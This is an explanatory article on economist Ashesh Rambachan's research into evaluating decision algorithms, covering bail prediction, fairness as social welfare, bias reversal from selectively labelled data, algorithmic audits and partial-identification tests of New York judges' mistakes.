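# Ashesh Rambachan on evaluating AI with economics and econometrics

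## Who Ashesh Rambachan is and why he separates prediction from decision

Ashesh Rambachan is an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who works on machine learning and econometrics, the branch of economics that develops statistical methods. Much of his research concerns algorithms that inform decisions about people, such as which defendants wait for trial in jail or which applicants get a loan. He received his doctorate from Harvard in 2022, spent a year at Microsoft Research New England and joined MIT as an assistant professor in 2023, according to his curriculum vitae (Rambachan, 2026). He writes mostly with co-authors, including the economists Sendhil Mullainathan and Jens Ludwig and the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg on algorithmic fairness. He has also worked with Amanda Coston and Jonathan Roth on what can be learned from incomplete or biased records, and with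 Keyon Vafa on tests of generative models, the kind of AI that produces text.

### Umbrellas and rain dances

Most of this work depends on a distinction from *Prediction Policy Problems* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2015), which three of Rambachan's later co-authors wrote with the physician Ziad Obermeyer. They imagine two policymakers. One faces a drought and must decide whether to invest in a rain dance. The other sees clouds and must decide whether to take an umbrella to work. The first needs to know whether dancing causes rain. The second needs to know only the chance of rain, because everyone knows what an umbrella does, and carrying one does not change the weather.

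A line of calculus makes the point exact. Let X₀ be the decision, Y the amount of rain and π the payoff. A small change in the decision then changes the payoff by

dπ/dX₀ = ∂π/∂X₀ + (∂π/∂Y) × (∂Y/∂X₀)

The first term is the direct payoff of the decision. For an umbrella, this depends on how much rain falls, so calculating it requires a forecast of Y. The second term contains ∂Y/∂X₀, the effect of the decision on the rain, which only causal research can estimate. A forecast is enough for the umbrella decision because carrying one doesn't affect the rain, so ∂Y/∂X₀ is zero. For the rain dance, ∂π/∂X₀ is zero because the dance can only help by bringing rain.

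Kleinberg and his co-authors argued that economists had concentrated on causal questions, such as whether a rain dance brings rain, and neglected predictive ones, such as whether it will rain and an umbrella is needed. Their main example is hip and knee replacement under Medicare, the American public health insurance for older people. The benefit of a new joint accrues over years, so a patient who dies within months has gone through the pain and expense for little benefit. They trained a model on the insurance claims of 65,395 patients and tested it on 32,695 others. About 4.2 percent of all patients died between one and twelve months after surgery, compared with 24 percent of the tenth with the highest predicted risk. In their simulation, giving those patients' operations to eligible patients with medium risk would avert about 10,500 futile procedures and redirect $158 million a year.

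They left out deaths in the first month because the operation may have caused them, and deaths caused by surgery belong to the causal, rain-dance half of the problem. They also had to assume that the riskiest patients do not benefit unusually much from a new joint. Doctor visits for joint pain, physical therapy and injections did not vary significantly with predicted risk, which indirectly supports this assumption.

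### A bail algorithm in two parts

Bail is mostly a prediction problem. A judge decides whether an arrested person waits for trial at home or in jail. The judge already knows that a jailed defendant cannot skip a hearing, but has to predict what the defendant would do if released. In *An Economic Perspective on Algorithmic Fairness*, Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues (2020) call such choices screening decisions, in which the decision maker selects some people from a larger pool based on a prediction of an unknown outcome. Hiring, credit approval and college admission are also screening decisions.

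An algorithm that makes such a choice has two parts. The prediction function uses a defendant's characteristics, such as age and criminal record, to estimate the chance that the defendant will miss court, say 25 percent. The decision rule turns that estimate into a choice, for instance by releasing everyone below 30 percent. Two counties could use the same prediction function and jail very different numbers of people because they set different cutoffs.

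More accurate predictions cannot settle where the cutoff should be. Suppose jailing a defendant does harm c through lost liberty and wages, and a missed hearing does harm m to the public. Releasing someone who has a probability p of missing the hearing does p × m of harm on average, so release is better whenever p is below c/m. A better model estimates p more accurately, but c and m remain judgements about what a person's freedom and a court's time are worth. Rambachan and the same three co-authors make this separation in *An Economic Approach to Regulating Algorithms* (2020), a theoretical paper in which a social planner's concern for equity changes the decision rule but not the prediction function.

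One problem with the estimate p is that it may predict the wrong outcome. The outcome of interest is what society cares about, such as whether a released defendant commits a crime. The algorithm trains on the measured outcome, a recorded stand-in for it. In this case, the records show only whether the police arrested the defendant again. The two outcomes differ by a measurement error, since some crimes don't lead to an arrest and some people are arrested without having committed a crime. An algorithm could therefore forecast arrests perfectly and still misjudge who is dangerous. The error will also differ between neighbourhoods if the police patrol one more heavily than another.

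The other problem is selective labels, which means that an outcome is recorded only for people who received a certain decision. A court learns whether a defendant would appear at a hearing only if the judge releases the defendant. Suppose 100 defendants have files that look identical. The judge, who also sees them in person, releases 60, and 12 of those miss their hearing, a rate of 20 percent. The files don't show whether the 40 in jail would have appeared. If all 40 would have, the rate for the whole group is 12 percent; if none would have, it is 52 percent. More files of the same kind would not narrow that range, because they would also lack outcomes for the people in jail. Anyone who reports 20 percent for all 100 is assuming that what the judge saw in the courtroom carried no information about who would miss a hearing.

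### What it means to evaluate an algorithm

The usual way to evaluate a predictive model is to check its accuracy on cases it did not see in training. For a bail algorithm, this tests only the prediction function, against the measured outcome, and only for defendants whom judges released. It does not test the decision rule or how busy people with their own views respond to the forecasts.

Forecasts often do little there. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) collects cases. An observational study of Wisconsin's system for identifying students likely to drop out of school suggested that it had weak or no effects on students' success. In a large pilot with jobseekers, caseworkers largely ignored software that recommended the best training or employment programme for each client. But at Georgia State University, a data-driven advising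 programme raised graduation rates by seven percentage points in a six-year randomised trial. That programme combined data with advising, so the trial does not isolate what the predictions contributed.

An error rate also means little unless we know how often people get the same decision wrong. Rambachan compares algorithms with the way decisions are made now. In MIT's *A data-driven approach to making better choices* (2024), an article about a course he taught with Mullainathan, he speaks of "producing a better outcome than what currently exists". A flawed algorithm can meet that standard if the judges it would replace are worse, but accuracy alone does not guarantee an improvement.

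"People rarely make decisions in isolation," Rambachan told Michael Blanding in a 2025 interview for *MIT Spectrum*. Judges and doctors already see software's suggestions when they decide, and anyone who studies their choices has to account for "algorithms in the loop based on data optimized in particular ways". He thinks people are bad at aggregating data but good at reading soft signs that no file records, so the best arrangement may combine people and algorithms. His 2024 study of bail in New York City suggests letting the algorithm handle the defendants on whom judges tend to err and leaving the rest to the judges. He does not expect judges with twenty years on the bench to welcome the idea.

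Even comparing an algorithm with people is easy to get wrong. Rambachan's newest work on this, with Jason Baron, Will Dobbie, Richard Lombardo and Joseph Ryan, studies child protective services in Michigan, where a screener decides whether to investigate an allegation and an investigator then decides whether to open a case. The abstract appears in the programme of Harvard CMSA's *Mathematical Economics Seminar* (2026), for a talk scheduled for September. When each stage was assessed separately, the screeners did significantly worse than an equally selective algorithm, while the investigators did roughly as well as the algorithm. These separate comparisons overstate what algorithms would achieve across the whole system, because a case left unaddressed at both stages counts twice in the algorithm's favour, although maltreatment can be prevented only once. The best investigators also gathered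 and used information during the investigation that the algorithm never had.

### Researchers who ask for more

Liu and colleagues reached a similar position. Their paper came out of a five-day workshop in Banff, Canada, and has more than thirty authors from computer science, statistics, law and the social sciences. Coston is one of them. Rambachan is not, but he spoke at a 2026 workshop of the same name at the Simons Institute in Berkeley. Liu and colleagues treat introducing a predictive tool as a change of policy, and want organisations to compare it with the "bureaucratic counterfactual", meaning what the office would do without the tool. In bail that is the judge's own discretion, so they and Rambachan agree on this point. In a shorter follow-up in *Bridging Predictions and Interventions*, Raji, Liu and colleagues (2026) keep the umbrella example and accept that prediction can be enough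 where decision makers already know what their decision does.

They object to targeting by risk when nobody knows whether the intervention works. Cook County, which includes Chicago, for a time used risk scores to recommend supervised release, which there meant electronic monitoring. Jail by its nature prevents a new offence outside, but a monitor may not. Suppose Y(0) is a person's outcome without the intervention, Y(1) is the outcome with it, and X is the person's characteristics. Targeting by risk ranks people by E[Y(0) | X], the expected outcome without the intervention. Targeting by effect ranks them by E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X], the expected change from intervening.

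The two rankings can disagree. Suppose one defendant has a 50 percent chance of missing court unsupervised and 48 percent with a monitor, and another has 30 percent and 15 percent. An office that ranks by risk would give the monitor to the first defendant, lowering the chance of a missed court date by 2 percentage points instead of 15. Liu and colleagues accept that there can be reasons to rank by need, since doing so can express a duty to the worst-off and baseline risk is easier to estimate than effects. They object that offices make this choice without noticing, by adopting whatever tool is available.

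In the 2026 paper, Raji and colleagues also propose measuring how a risk score changes decisions separately from how those decisions change outcomes, because a score cannot improve anything until somebody acts on it. If a tool fails, the two measurements show whether to fix the way staff use the score or the intervention itself. They note that New York City publishes an extensive validation of its pretrial tool but no account of how release decisions vary with the score. They add that targeting is one of several ways to improve outcomes, and cite research in which expanding access to a programme increased welfare more than better predictions of who should get it.

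That last demand falls outside Rambachan's formal models. In Rambachan and colleagues' work on regulation, the planner can admit at most a fixed fraction of the population and chooses whom to admit, but cannot raise the fraction. Rambachan's outlook is closer to the demand than these models suggest. In their other 2020 paper, Rambachan and colleagues wrote that gaps between groups in the underlying outcome come from social conditions, which may call for policies that intervene earlier. The Michigan study estimates the effects of algorithms throughout a system rather than at a single decision point.

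The critics' point also applies to the plain bail case, however. The cost c in the cutoff c/m includes the effects of jail on a defendant's job and chances of conviction, and a forecast of missed hearings can't reveal those causal effects. A pure prediction function can be enough for one part of the algorithm, but the decision rule still depends on the answer to a causal question.

Four arguments recur across Rambachan's work, though he has not himself grouped them into one doctrine. First, prediction and decision are separate tasks, and an evaluation of an algorithm has to cover both. Second, fairness should follow from a stated social goal, written as a formula that scores the results of decisions, rather than from a statistical condition placed on a model's predictions. Third, when the records cannot give a single answer, as with the 40 defendants in jail, researchers should report the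 range of answers that the data and stated assumptions allow. Fourth, a generative model that answers well may still lack a coherent picture of its subject, so researchers should test for that picture directly.

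## Theoretical work: fairness as part of social welfare

Computer scientists who study fair algorithms usually begin with a fairness metric, a statistical condition on a model's predictions or errors across groups. They then look for the most accurate prediction function that meets it. In the slides for a 2020 talk, Rambachan and colleagues wrote this procedure as

min over f of (1/N) Σ L(Yᵢ, Wᵢ; f), subject to f being "fair"

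where f is the prediction function, Yᵢ and Wᵢ are the outcome and characteristics of person i, and L is the penalty for a wrong prediction. They acknowledge how influential this approach has been, but think fairness should come in at a different point.

### Metrics that cannot all hold

Statistical parity, a familiar fairness metric, requires a model to put the same share of every group in the favourable class. Another metric requires equal error rates across groups. A third, calibration, requires a given score to correspond to the same rate of the outcome in every group, so that 60 percent of the people with a 60 percent risk score have the outcome, whichever group they belong to. These conditions conflict when the base rate, or average rate of the outcome, differs between groups.

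Suppose a court labels defendants high-risk or low-risk. In both group A and group B, 60 percent of high-risk defendants and 10 percent of low-risk defendants miss their hearing, so the labels are calibrated. In group A, 50 of every 100 defendants miss a hearing, so 80 must have the high-risk label. In group B, only 20 of every 100 miss a hearing, and 20 have the label. Among the defendants who turn up, 32 of 50 in group A have the high-risk label (64 percent), compared with 8 of 80 in group B (10 percent). The court cannot equalise these error rates with the same information unless it lets the labels mean different things for the two groups.

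Kleinberg and Mullainathan, with Manish Raghavan, were among those who proved that such conflicts are general. Outside special cases such as perfect prediction, a designer has to give up at least one metric. Rambachan and colleagues also object that a model can satisfy a metric and still lead to unequal results. They cite 2018 work by Lydia Liu and others in which statistical parity could worsen a disadvantaged group's average outcomes over time.

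### Starting from the social goal

Their alternative follows the way economists study taxes: write down what society wants, then work out which policy achieves it. Consider a programme that admits people from two groups. For people in group g with characteristics w, θ(g, w) is the average outcome of interest, P(g, w) is their share of the population and t(g, w) is the probability that the programme admits them. The social welfare function is

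welfare = Σ ψ(g) × θ(g, w) × t(g, w) × P(g, w)

where ψ(g) is the weight that society puts on outcomes in group g. The programme has room for only a fraction C of the population, so Σ t(g, w) × P(g, w) can't exceed C. A higher weight for the disadvantaged group expresses a concern for equity.

Every admission uses up one place, so the planner's best policy is to rank people by ψ × θ and admit from the top until the places run out. Suppose the weights are 1 for the advantaged group and 1.2 for the disadvantaged group. A disadvantaged applicant with a predicted outcome of 0.60 scores 0.72 and outranks an advantaged applicant with a predicted outcome of 0.66, though neither prediction has changed. If the places run out at a weighted score of 0.69, the cutoff for the predicted outcome is 0.69 for the advantaged group and 0.575 for the disadvantaged group.

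Rambachan and his co-authors call this equity irrelevance. The weights change the cutoffs but not the prediction function. A planner who cares a great deal about equity still wants the most accurate predictions available, using group membership if it improves accuracy, because discarding information can only make her ranking worse.

The result holds even if the records are biased. Suppose an employer has only performance reviews, and believes that managers rate women five points lower than equally productive men. She should train the model on the reviews, with gender included, then add five points to the women's predictions before applying the cutoffs. She should ignore the reviews only if she thinks they carry no information about productivity.

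But the five points come from the employer's beliefs. The reviews would look the same if managers were fair and women were less productive, and collecting more reviews would not show which explanation is true. In their talk, Rambachan and colleagues asked whether a planner could specify such beliefs in full. They also asked whether a planner who guards against the worst case, instead of averaging over her beliefs, might have reason to adopt a fairness metric after all. The irrelevance result therefore depends on a planner who can put a probability on everything, and they left open what happens when she can't.

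Lily Hu and Yiling Chen have studied the link between metrics and welfare in reverse. According to Rambachan and colleagues, Hu and Chen's 2018 paper starts with a prediction function and derives the welfare functions it would maximise. This makes the metric and welfare approaches look less opposed, since a designer who picks a metric may be implicitly choosing welfare weights. In a 2020 paper, Hu and Chen found that a stricter fairness constraint can leave both groups worse off, which supports Rambachan's preference for stating the goal directly.

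The economist Maximilian Kasy also prefers welfare to fairness, but goes further. In 2021 he and Rediet Abebe objected that fairness metrics allow inequality wherever merit seems to justify it, leave out inequality within groups and don't address who gets to choose an algorithm's objective. In his follow-up, *Algorithmic bias inequality*, Kasy argues that improving the welfare of people who are worse off should take priority.

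Rambachan's function can partly address Kasy and Abebe's concerns. Its weights may vary with characteristics other than group, such as income. In an appendix, Rambachan and colleagues also show that the outcome of interest can be the benefit a person gets from admission. In their hiring example, though, the outcome is output, so a weight of 1.2 adds only 0.02 to a disadvantaged applicant's prediction of 0.10, however badly the applicant needs the job. The model also takes the weights as given, so it doesn't address Kasy and Abebe's question about power.

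### A test on college admissions

The irrelevance result first appeared, in a simpler form, in *Algorithmic Fairness* (2018), by Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, including Rambachan. The paper argues against the common practice of "blinding" algorithms to race and tests the argument on college admissions. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2019), by his three co-authors and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, gives the details.

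The data come from a US Department of Education survey that followed students from eighth grade in 1988 until 2000. The sample has 4,274 white and 469 Black students who attended a four-year college. The researchers predicted who would have a college grade average below 2.75, then simulated a college that admits half of the sample. They compared three models while holding the share of admitted students with low grades at 14 percent. The admitted class was 7 percent Black with a race-blind model, 11 percent with a model that first removed average differences between the groups' school records, and 19 percent with a model that used race.

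The race-aware model did better because school records predicted college grades differently for Black and white students. Some Black students whom the race-blind model had placed among the riskiest were in the race-aware model's safest tenth. The 2019 paper gives a made-up example of how this can happen. In it, managers' ratings are informative about men, but the managers give every woman the lowest rating. A model that includes each worker's gender can disregard the ratings for women, while a gender-blind model has to treat a low rating the same way for everyone.

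The test is good evidence that blinding can hurt the group it is meant to protect, but weaker evidence of how large the gain would be at an actual college. Black students were a tenth of the sample, so on the raw counts, admitting half the sample to form a class that is 19 percent Black would mean admitting nearly all the Black students. The data also leave out everyone who never went to a four-year college, whose grades nobody can observe.

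The law also prevents American universities and employers from simply adopting the race-specific cutoffs that the welfare function recommends. In 2019, *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* noted that the Supreme Court allowed universities to consider race for the sake of diversity, but in 2023 the Court ruled against the race-conscious admissions programmes of Harvard and the University of North Carolina. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers from adjusting employment test scores, or using different cutoffs, on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Kleinberg, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Sunstein acknowledged that courts would be uncomfortable with race-aware algorithms, but thought the discomfort might be a mistake.

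If the law requires one rule for everyone, it is harder to keep predictions separate from cutoffs. Take two applicants with a predicted outcome of 0.60, one from a postcode where 90 percent of people belong to the disadvantaged group and the other from a postcode where 10 percent do. A planner who gives the disadvantaged group a weight of 1.2 and everyone else a weight of 1, but cannot use group membership, would value the first applicant at 0.60 × (0.10 + 1.2 × 0.90), about 0.71, and the second at about 0.61. Her concern for equity affects how she scores each applicant, and she has a reason to use postcode even if it doesn't help predict the outcome.

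### Where a gap between groups comes from

When an algorithm gives two groups different average predictions, people often assume that the algorithm is at fault. In their other 2020 paper, Rambachan and colleagues split the gap into three parts:

gap in predictions = gap in base rates + gap in measurement error + gap in estimation error

Suppose a model predicts arrest for 30 percent of one group and 18 percent of another. Of the 12-point gap, 4 points might come from a real difference in crime, 6 from heavier policing of the first group, and 2 from the model's mistakes. A better measure of crime and more training data could remove 8 points. The remaining 4 come from conditions outside the algorithm. Researchers can't determine the actual split from arrest records alone, so the formula is more useful for deciding what kind of remedy to look for than for measuring each part's contribution.

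The best-known case of a badly chosen outcome is a health-care algorithm that Obermeyer, Mullainathan and others studied in 2019. It affected the care of millions of American patients and was meant to direct the sickest into programmes that coordinate their treatment. But it predicted how much a patient's care would cost, which produced large racial disparities in who got into the programmes.

Rambachan and colleagues offer two readings of the case. The designers may have chosen cost for convenience because health is hard to reduce to one number, in which case they need a better measure. Or hospitals and insurers may have wanted to predict cost itself, in which case their goal differs from society's. The second reading is a bigger problem for the welfare approach. Rambachan and his co-authors concede that a social welfare function requires agreement on the outcome, which may not exist in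 bail, sentencing and hiring.

### When biased records reverse the bias

The equity irrelevance result also assumes that the training data are a random sample of the population. Data with selective labels aren't, and a prejudiced decision maker may have determined whose outcomes were recorded. Rambachan and Roth (2019) showed in *Bias In, Bias Out?* that an algorithm trained on such data can favor the group the decision maker was prejudiced against, contrary to the usual view that it will inherit the prejudice.

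Their main example is police searches. An officer sees the recorded characteristics X, the race R (1 for African Americans) and other signs U that never enter the records, such as nervous behaviour. Y is 1 if the person is carrying contraband, c is the cost of a search, and τ is the extra payoff that a prejudiced officer gets from searching an African American. The officer searches when

E[Y | X, U, R] ≥ c − τR

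so a larger τ means a lower bar for searching African Americans. Suppose half of the pedestrians with a certain file are nervous and carry contraband 30 percent of the time, and half are calm and carry it 10 percent of the time. With a bar of 20 percent, officers search only the nervous ones, and the records show contraband in 30 percent of searches. If prejudice lowers the bar to 5 percent for Black pedestrians, officers search all of them, and the records show 20 percent. A model trained on these searches will predict 30 percent for white pedestrians and 20 percent for Black pedestrians with the same file. It would recommend fewer searches of Black pedestrians than a model trained on the records of unprejudiced officers.

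Rambachan and Roth call this bias reversal. It can also happen in hiring, when a prejudiced manager hires only exceptionally strong Black applicants and the model learns from those hires that Black employees perform well. Bias reversal requires selective labels, a decision maker with prejudiced tastes, and unrecorded information that influences the decision.

The bias carries over directly to the model if the designer trains it to predict the human decision instead of the outcome. The more often officers search Black pedestrians, the more searches of them such a model predicts. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) describes a real case in which a medical school trained a program on its past admissions decisions, and the program discriminated against women and people with an immigrant background. The bias also carries over if the designer fills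 in missing outcomes with zeros, for instance by recording every untested patient as healthy.

Rambachan and Roth illustrated the result with records of more than 350,000 searches from New York City's stop-and-frisk programme between 2008 and 2013. They treated the officer's stated reason for the stop as the unrecorded information and deleted searches to simulate different degrees of prejudice. As the simulated prejudice grew, a model trained to predict contraband placed fewer African Americans in the riskier half, while models trained in the other two ways placed more there. Because the prejudice was simulated, the exercise shows that the mechanism works with realistic data, but not whether actual police records reverse bias.

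They note other limits. The result assumes that officers record contraband honestly, and it could fail if they plant evidence or ignore it. Prejudice that comes from stereotypes rather than taste might also have different effects. If the model can't use race, the direction of the bias depends on how well the other characteristics reveal race. They also don't claim that a model with reversed bias is fair. In hiring, its predictions for the disfavoured group become less accurate as the prejudice grows, though the errors favour that group.

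### Regulating firms that may discriminate

Private firms, not a benevolent planner, make most hiring and lending decisions. In the second half of *An Economic Approach to Regulating Algorithms*, Rambachan and colleagues therefore make the planner a regulator. Some firms are prejudiced and put less weight on the disadvantaged group's outcomes. The regulator doesn't know which firms these are or which characteristics predict productivity. Her only tool is to ban firms from using certain characteristics in their decisions.

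Even if the use of group membership is banned, a prejudiced firm can look for signs of it in other data. Suppose the firm gives disadvantaged workers' output a weight of 0.8. Of the two earlier applicants from different postcodes, both with predictions of 0.60, it values the one from the mostly disadvantaged postcode at 0.60 × (0.10 + 0.8 × 0.90), about 0.49, and the other at about 0.59. It will therefore use postcode to screen people out, even if postcode doesn't help predict how well they work.

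The regulator could ban postcodes too. But at another firm, postcode may help predict who will arrive on time, and the ban would make an unprejudiced employer's predictions less accurate. Every characteristic she allows improves some predictions and gives prejudiced firms more room to discriminate. She has to set one policy for the whole market, so some discrimination remains whenever prejudice would change a firm's preferred ranking.

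Now suppose that firms use algorithms and must disclose their training data, training procedure and decision rule. Rambachan and colleagues call this an algorithmic audit. The regulator can then check which characteristics predict the outcome at each firm. If a firm uses postcode and postcode doesn't predict the outcome, she knows the firm is using it to discriminate. She lets each firm use every predictive characteristic except group membership, and bans the rest.

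A prejudiced firm might still try to discriminate through the predictive characteristics. This cannot happen under the model's assumption that characteristics with lower predicted outcomes are more common in the disadvantaged group. Prejudice then lowers the value the firm places on files that already rank lower, so the order doesn't change. Prejudiced and unprejudiced firms with the same prediction function and number of places therefore hire the same people, and discrimination falls to zero.

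In the model, disclosing only the decision rule doesn't help the regulator. She sees that a firm uses postcode but can't tell whether postcode predicts productivity, so she still faces the same tradeoff. The model somewhat understates the value of partial disclosure, because it assumes she can already see the rules human managers use. In reality she would have to infer those rules from past decisions, whereas a firm that uses an algorithm has to write its rule down. In the talk, Rambachan and colleagues pointed out that the number of decisions needed for a reliable test can grow exponentially with the number of characteristics.

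The paper has the planner use group membership in the first half and ban it from decisions in the second because the two halves make different assumptions. In the first half, group membership can improve predictions, and the planner needs it to weight the groups differently. In the second, it adds no information once the other characteristics are known, and the regulator wants only to stop discrimination, with no further preference for the disadvantaged group. Banning it then has no downside for the regulator and removes the easiest way to discriminate.

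But race did add information in the college admissions test. If that is common, the ban has a drawback that the theorem does not account for.

The zero-discrimination result needs other strong assumptions too:

- Firms and society agree on the outcome. An insurer that honestly predicts cost could pass the audit and still neglect sick patients.
- Discrimination comes only from taste, which excludes stereotypes and other mistaken beliefs.
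- The audit reveals the true relationship between characteristics and outcomes. Real data are finite, and with selective labels even a complete set of files may give an auditor only a range of answers.

Rambachan and colleagues concede all three at least in part. They assume that the regulator wants only to end discrimination, and they describe this assumption as strong.

### Regulators who see less

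Full disclosure may be unrealistic, since modern models can be too complicated to describe completely and firms want to protect their secrets. Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2021), in *Unpacking the Black Box*, studied a regulator who sees only a simple summary of a model, based on a few key variables. They show that requiring models simple enough to understand fully is inefficient unless the regulator's goals differ greatly from the firm's or simple models predict almost as well as complex ones.

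They tested the alternatives on credit records, with more than 500 characteristics and over 200,000 borrowers in the training data. An unregulated lender with a complex model was 4.5 percentage points more likely to approve non-minority applicants than minority applicants. Requiring a very simple model reduced the gap by only 1 point and made the predictions considerably worse. Allowing a complex model but limiting a general summary of it cut the gap to 0.9 points. Limiting a summary that focused on the variables most closely related to group differences brought the gap close to zero, and the predictions remained good.

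The regulator got most of what she wanted without full disclosure, which is encouraging for Rambachan's broader case. This result also weakens the case for reading his theorem to mean that anything short of a full audit is of little use. The two results are compatible because the theorem concerns disclosure of the decision rule alone, while Blattner and colleagues let the regulator choose what the summary measures.

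Gillis, Nelson and Spiess (2024), in *Regulating Algorithms*, also ask when a regulator should act. She can set rules before training, such as a ban on certain characteristics, judge a trained model before the firm uses it, or wait and judge the results. Rules set before training are rigid, and judging only the results can punish a lender for a recession. The second option is hard to apply to human decision makers, who have no finished rule to inspect in advance. It may also be expensive, since someone has to examine the data and the model, and a regulator with a small budget might do better to inspect models only after something has gone wrong.

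## Evidence from courts and lenders: auditing with incomplete data

Court and bank records lack outcomes for jailed defendants and rejected applicants, which is the selective labels problem. In much of his empirical work, Rambachan studies what researchers can still learn from such records and what they must assume to learn more.

### From a number to a range

Suppose a judge releases 700 of 1,000 defendants, and 70 of those released miss their hearing. The rate for all 1,000 lies between 7 percent, if all 300 defendants in jail would have appeared, and 37 percent, if none of them would have. Econometricians call this approach partial identification. They report every answer that fits the data and the stated assumptions.

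Records from a second judge can narrow the range. Suppose the court assigns cases at random, and a more lenient judge releases 900 of 1,000 similar defendants. Of those released, 108 (12 percent) miss their hearing. Anywhere from none to all of the 100 people the second judge jailed would have missed theirs, so the total if everyone were released is between 108 and 208. The same range applies to the first judge's 1,000 defendants, because the two groups are similar. Seventy of the people the first judge released missed a hearing, so between 38 and 138 of the 300 people that judge jailed would have missed one, or about 13 to 46 percent.

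Without the second judge, that rate could have been anything from 0 to 100 percent. The calculation requires only that the two judges see similar defendants. The judges can have different values, and the lenient judge may jail some people the strict one would release.

### What counts as a mistake

In *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, Rambachan (2024) uses such ranges to test whether judges misjudge risk. A judge who jails low-risk defendants and releases high-risk ones may be misjudging risk, but could also think jail harms some defendants more than others, or have learned something in the courtroom that the files don't record.

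Rambachan proves that, without further assumptions, these explanations can account for any pattern of decisions. If every characteristic in the file may affect the judge's values, a researcher can always fit the decisions with a separate cutoff for each kind of defendant, as long as the jailed defendants of that kind could have been at least as risky as the released ones. That condition always holds if the missing outcomes could take any value, because the judge might have seen in court that every jailed defendant was certain to abscond.

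The test therefore needs two assumptions. The first, an exclusion restriction, is that some characteristics affect a decision only through the judge's beliefs about the outcome. For example, a researcher might allow for the judge being more lenient towards young defendants, but assume that past missed hearings affect the decision only as a sign of future ones. The second is a limit on what the missing outcomes could be, which the random assignment of judges can provide.

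Suppose the 1,000 defendants in the example are young and white with clean records, and at most 46 percent of those jailed would have missed court. The same judge also releases young white defendants with long records, and 55 percent of them miss court. A judge with accurate beliefs releases anyone whose risk is below a cutoff set by the judge's values. Some of the released defendants with long records had a risk of at least 55 percent, so the cutoff must be at least that high. But some of the jailed defendants with clean records had a risk of 46 percent or less, so the cutoff can't be above 46 percent. No cutoff fits both facts, and private information can't explain them, because the averages already include whatever the judge noticed in court.

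Rambachan calls this a misranking. Among defendants who share every characteristic that may affect the judge's values, a judge with accurate beliefs must satisfy

highest observed rate in any released group ≤ lowest upper bound in any jailed group

He also proves the converse for judges who give each kind of error a fixed weight. If the condition holds throughout, some set of values and private information would make all their decisions sensible. To find more mistakes than this test does, researchers would have to assume more.

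### Twenty-five judges in New York

Rambachan describes the test in detail in a draft he circulated in 2021 and revised in October 2022. The data cover 1,460,462 cases from arrests in New York City between November 2008 and November 2013, of which 758,027 involved a release decision. Further exclusions left about 569,000 cases and 265 judges. He tested the 25 judges with the most cases, each of whom had heard at least 5,000.

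A rotating calendar sets the judges' shifts, and lawyers have little influence over which judge hears a case. Rambachan checked whether lenient judges received different kinds of defendants than stricter judges. The differences were small, although a statistical test rejected random assignment among young Black defendants.

The files were too detailed to compare directly. Even with every characteristic reduced to a yes or no, there were 134,062 kinds of defendant, with about four cases each. Rambachan therefore trained a model on defendants whom other judges had released, and used it to sort each judge's defendants into ten risk bands. He checked whether released defendants in the riskier half missed court at a higher rate than the upper bound on the rate for jailed defendants in the safer half. If the model predicts badly, the test may miss some of a judge's mistakes, but it won't report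 mistakes the judge didn't make.

When judges' values could depend on a defendant's race and age, 12 of the 25 judges failed the test. With this many tests, some judges would fail by chance. After a correction for this, 5 judges, or 20 percent, still failed. When values could depend on race and on whether the charge was a felony, 8 still failed after the same correction. The published abstract reports that "at least 20%" of judges in New York City make systematic mistakes, but this minimum applies to the city's busiest judges, who may not be typical of the rest.

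The judges who failed responded too little to differences in risk. For example, such a judge might treat an 80 percent risk as 67 percent and a 20 percent risk as 33 percent. Each judge's largest misranking involved defendants in the safest or riskiest fifth, and most of these misrankings involved Black defendants.

In *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*, Rambachan and Ludwig (2024) also estimated how common mistakes were among judges who failed before the correction. For the median judge, the bound on the share of mistaken decisions was 31 percent when values could depend on race and age, and 24 percent when they could depend on race and felony charges.

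### Is the judge wrong, or the assumption?

A judge can fail the test because the exclusion restriction is false. Rambachan and Ludwig give the example of family circumstances, which a judge may hear about in court but which aren't in the data. Suppose caring for children makes a defendant more likely to miss a hearing and also makes jail more harmful. A judge might release such a defendant despite knowing the risk is higher, and the test could count this as a mistake.

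Allowing values to depend on race, age or a felony charge covers only some of these possibilities. Felonies range from theft to murder, and a judge may jail someone accused of murder who would almost certainly appear in court. Other preferences would make the test too forgiving. A judge who dislikes releasing people with long records, whatever their risk, would jail more of the riskiest defendants and be less likely to fail the test.

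Judges may also have goals other than getting defendants to court. Under New York's rules at the time, they were supposed to consider only the risk of a missed hearing, but they may also have worried about crime. When Rambachan and Ludwig counted either a missed hearing or a new arrest as misconduct, at least 64 percent of the 25 judges failed. When they let each judge give separate weights to missed hearings, non-violent crime and violent crime, at least 20 percent still failed. The second check is more persuasive because it doesn't require the researchers to decide how much each outcome should matter to a judge.

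Passing the test is weak evidence that a judge predicts well. In the worked case, the upper bound for the jailed defendants was 46 percent, so a judge who released another group, 40 percent of whom missed court, would pass even if only 15 percent of the jailed defendants would have missed court. All 25 judges passed when Rambachan and Ludwig looked only at defendants with middling risk, but the ranges may have been too wide to reveal errors among people whose risks were similar. The results may also be out of date, since New York changed its bail rules substantially in 2019.

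### Stronger assumptions, single answers

Other researchers have used the same courts' records to get single estimates. In 2018, Kleinberg, Ludwig, Mullainathan and two computer scientists compared an algorithm with the combined decisions of New York's judges. Rambachan argues that this comparison can reveal mistakes only if all the judges share the same values, those values don't vary with the defendant's characteristics, and the judges' private information doesn't differ. His own test examines each judge separately and needs none of these assumptions. Kleinberg and his co-authors did check how their results would change if jailed defendants were riskier than released ones with similar files.

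In a 2022 study, David Arnold, Will Dobbie and Peter Hull measured racial discrimination in the city's bail decisions by extrapolating from the more lenient judges. The worked case shows how this can produce a single number. The first judge releases 70 percent of defendants, and 7 percent of all defendants are released and miss court. The second judge releases 90 percent, and 10.8 percent of all defendants are released and miss court. A straight line through these two points implies that 12.7 percent would miss court if everyone were released, and that 19 percent of the people the first judge jailed would have missed court.

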